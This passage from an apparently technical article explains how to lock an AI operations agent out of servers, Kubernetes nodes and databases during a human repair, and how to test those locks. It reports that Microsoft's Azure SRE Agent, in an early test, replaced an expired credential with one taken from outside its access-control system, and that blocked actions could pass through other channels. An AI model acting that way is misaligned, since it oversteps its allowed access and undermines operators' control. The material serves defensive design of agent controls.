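It also misses anything that runs under another identity, such as a scheduled job the agent created last week. The agent might have access to a second token in a configuration file, or to an administrator account on the database machine. The team would need a complete list of the agent's credentials before the repair, and few teams are likely to have one.

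### Several people at work

Suppose a storage specialist joins the engineer at 2:10 pm to examine the disk and finishes first. The table compares using a single flag on node-7 with using a list of holders.

| Time | What happens | Single flag | List of holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The engineer locks the node | Locked | Engineer |
| 14:10 | The specialist locks the node | Locked | Engineer, specialist |
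| 14:40 | The specialist finishes and unlocks | Open | Engineer |
| 15:30 | The engineer finishes and unlocks | Open | Nobody, so the node opens |

With the flag, the agent can use the node for the last 50 minutes of the engineer's work.

The AWS design can work for a group if each person attaches a separate denial to the agent's role. Any denial overrides every permission, so AWS refuses the agent until the last denial is removed. Two people shouldn't share one denial or one `repair-holder` tag, because the first to finish would remove it for both.

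In Kubernetes, each person could have a separate annotation on the node. The admission policy would refuse changes from anyone who isn't a holder, and would let each holder remove only their own annotation. It would also have to keep the node cordoned until no holder annotations were left.

A single flag disables the database login. The first person to re-enable the login lets the agent back in, even if others still need it locked out, so a group using the third design needs a shared list and one person responsible for restoring access.

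Kubernetes already has a feature that works like a factory crew's lockbox. An object can carry a list of finalizers, each naming a job that must finish before Kubernetes deletes the object. When someone requests deletion, Kubernetes marks the object for deletion but keeps it in place. Each controller does its cleanup and removes its own finalizer, and Kubernetes deletes the object once the list is empty.

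Finalizers would make a poor lock for the repair, though. They delay deletion but don't prevent other changes, and anyone who can edit the object can usually remove someone else's finalizer. Kubernetes also can't cancel a deletion once someone has requested it. If the agent tried to delete node-7's object during the repair, Kubernetes would delete it as soon as the last finalizer was gone.

### Test the lock as the agent

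Before touching the order tables, the engineer should attempt a harmless change using the agent's identity. The test works best in three steps:

1. Before locking, make the change as the agent and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise, a later refusal might come from a mistyped name or an expired password.
2. Apply the lock and repeat the change. The system should now refuse it.
3. Make a similar change as the engineer, to confirm that the lock hasn't blocked the repair.

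For the AWS design, the change could be a new description on one of the server's network rules, if the denial covers that action. In Kubernetes, the engineer can safely test an uncordon with a server-side dry run, which sends the request through the admission checks without saving the result. For the third design, the engineer would try to log in to the database with the agent's account and make a read-only request with the agent's token.

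The engineer has to test the lock through the routes the agent actually uses. If the agent has both an MCP connector and a command line, the engineer should try both, because AWS adds its MCP mark only to requests made through the connector.

A rule can also stop working while its text stays the same. Some teams once blocked AWS's MCP server by denying the special actions it used. AWS now says these actions "no longer have any effect", so an old policy that denies them still looks like a lock but doesn't block access.

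### Microsoft's rebuild of Azure SRE Agent

These three designs add a lock around an agent that already has credentials. Microsoft went further with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test, the agent replaced an expired credential with one it got from outside the system meant to control its access. Microsoft concluded that an agent can interfere with any control it can reach, and rebuilt the product to enforce its controls where the agent cannot reach them.

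The agent's tools and the code it writes now run in their own small virtual machine. The software that applies policy and issues credentials runs outside it, and the virtual machine can open network connections only if that software allows them.

When a tool needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder instead of a password or token. The tool sends its request with the placeholder to a proxy outside the virtual machine. The proxy checks whether the agent is allowed to make the request and, if so, swaps the placeholder for a short-lived credential and forwards the request. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, the agent can push a change to one repository without holding a credential that would work on another.

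Microsoft lets the agent use this access to read production systems freely, but a person must approve any changes, and the system blocks deletions. The company is building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes through, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Microsoft calls this guard the least settled part of the design. When someone asks the agent for help, the agent can't do more than that person is allowed to do.

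The proxy would be a good isolation point for the database repair, because the engineer could have it stop issuing credentials for the order database and the agent would have no lasting credential to use instead. Microsoft doesn't describe a lock of this kind, so a team would have to add it. Without one, an approver who hadn't heard about the repair could still allow a restart.

Microsoft is describing its own product, and it gives no figures for how often the agent caused harm before or after the change. It is fairly open about the gaps it has found. The agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different channel, and an MCP server that Microsoft had approved could later expand what it did. Microsoft has closed both gaps, but a team using this approach would still need to test each route.

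### What these locks cost

A lock that the agent can't release also blocks changes that would help. Suppose the database's disk fills up at 2:50 pm, during the repair. The agent would normally enlarge the disk within a minute, but the denial on the server prevents this, and the database stops. A narrower denial could allow the agent to add disk space, though someone would have to think of that beforehand. Otherwise, a person who can make the change needs to be available throughout the repair.

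The denial, the annotation and the disabled login all stay in place until someone removes them. This is right for a lockout, but people will forget some. Locking an agent out of a database may cause no visible harm for days, until someone has to get up at night to fix a fault that the agent would have fixed. The team should regularly list every active lock with its holder, and use its emergency procedure if the holder is away.

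Separate identities also take work. Each of the shop's agents would need its own cloud role, Kubernetes account, database login and hosting token. AWS recommends tagging agent roles so that a team can find them. It also recommends reviewing the roles every quarter, because developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains tools and rarely remove the old ones.

Refusals can also break software that isn't built to handle them. If the engineer applies the AWS denial while the agent is halfway through a Terraform run, the run can't save its state or remove its lock, so the engineer should let the run finish first. In Kubernetes, a controller whose requests are refused by the policy will usually keep retrying, and the resources it manages won't be updated in the meantime.

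A badly written admission rule can do more damage. *KEP-5793* describes how a webhook, an admission check that runs as a separate program, could interfere with the requests Kubernetes uses to check logins and permissions, locking the cluster out of its own access system. A policy inside the API server doesn't depend on a separate program, but a mistake in its expression could still block every change to every node. The team can reduce this risk by setting a new policy to "Audit" for a few days, checking which controllers it would have blocked, and adding exemptions before switching it to "Deny".
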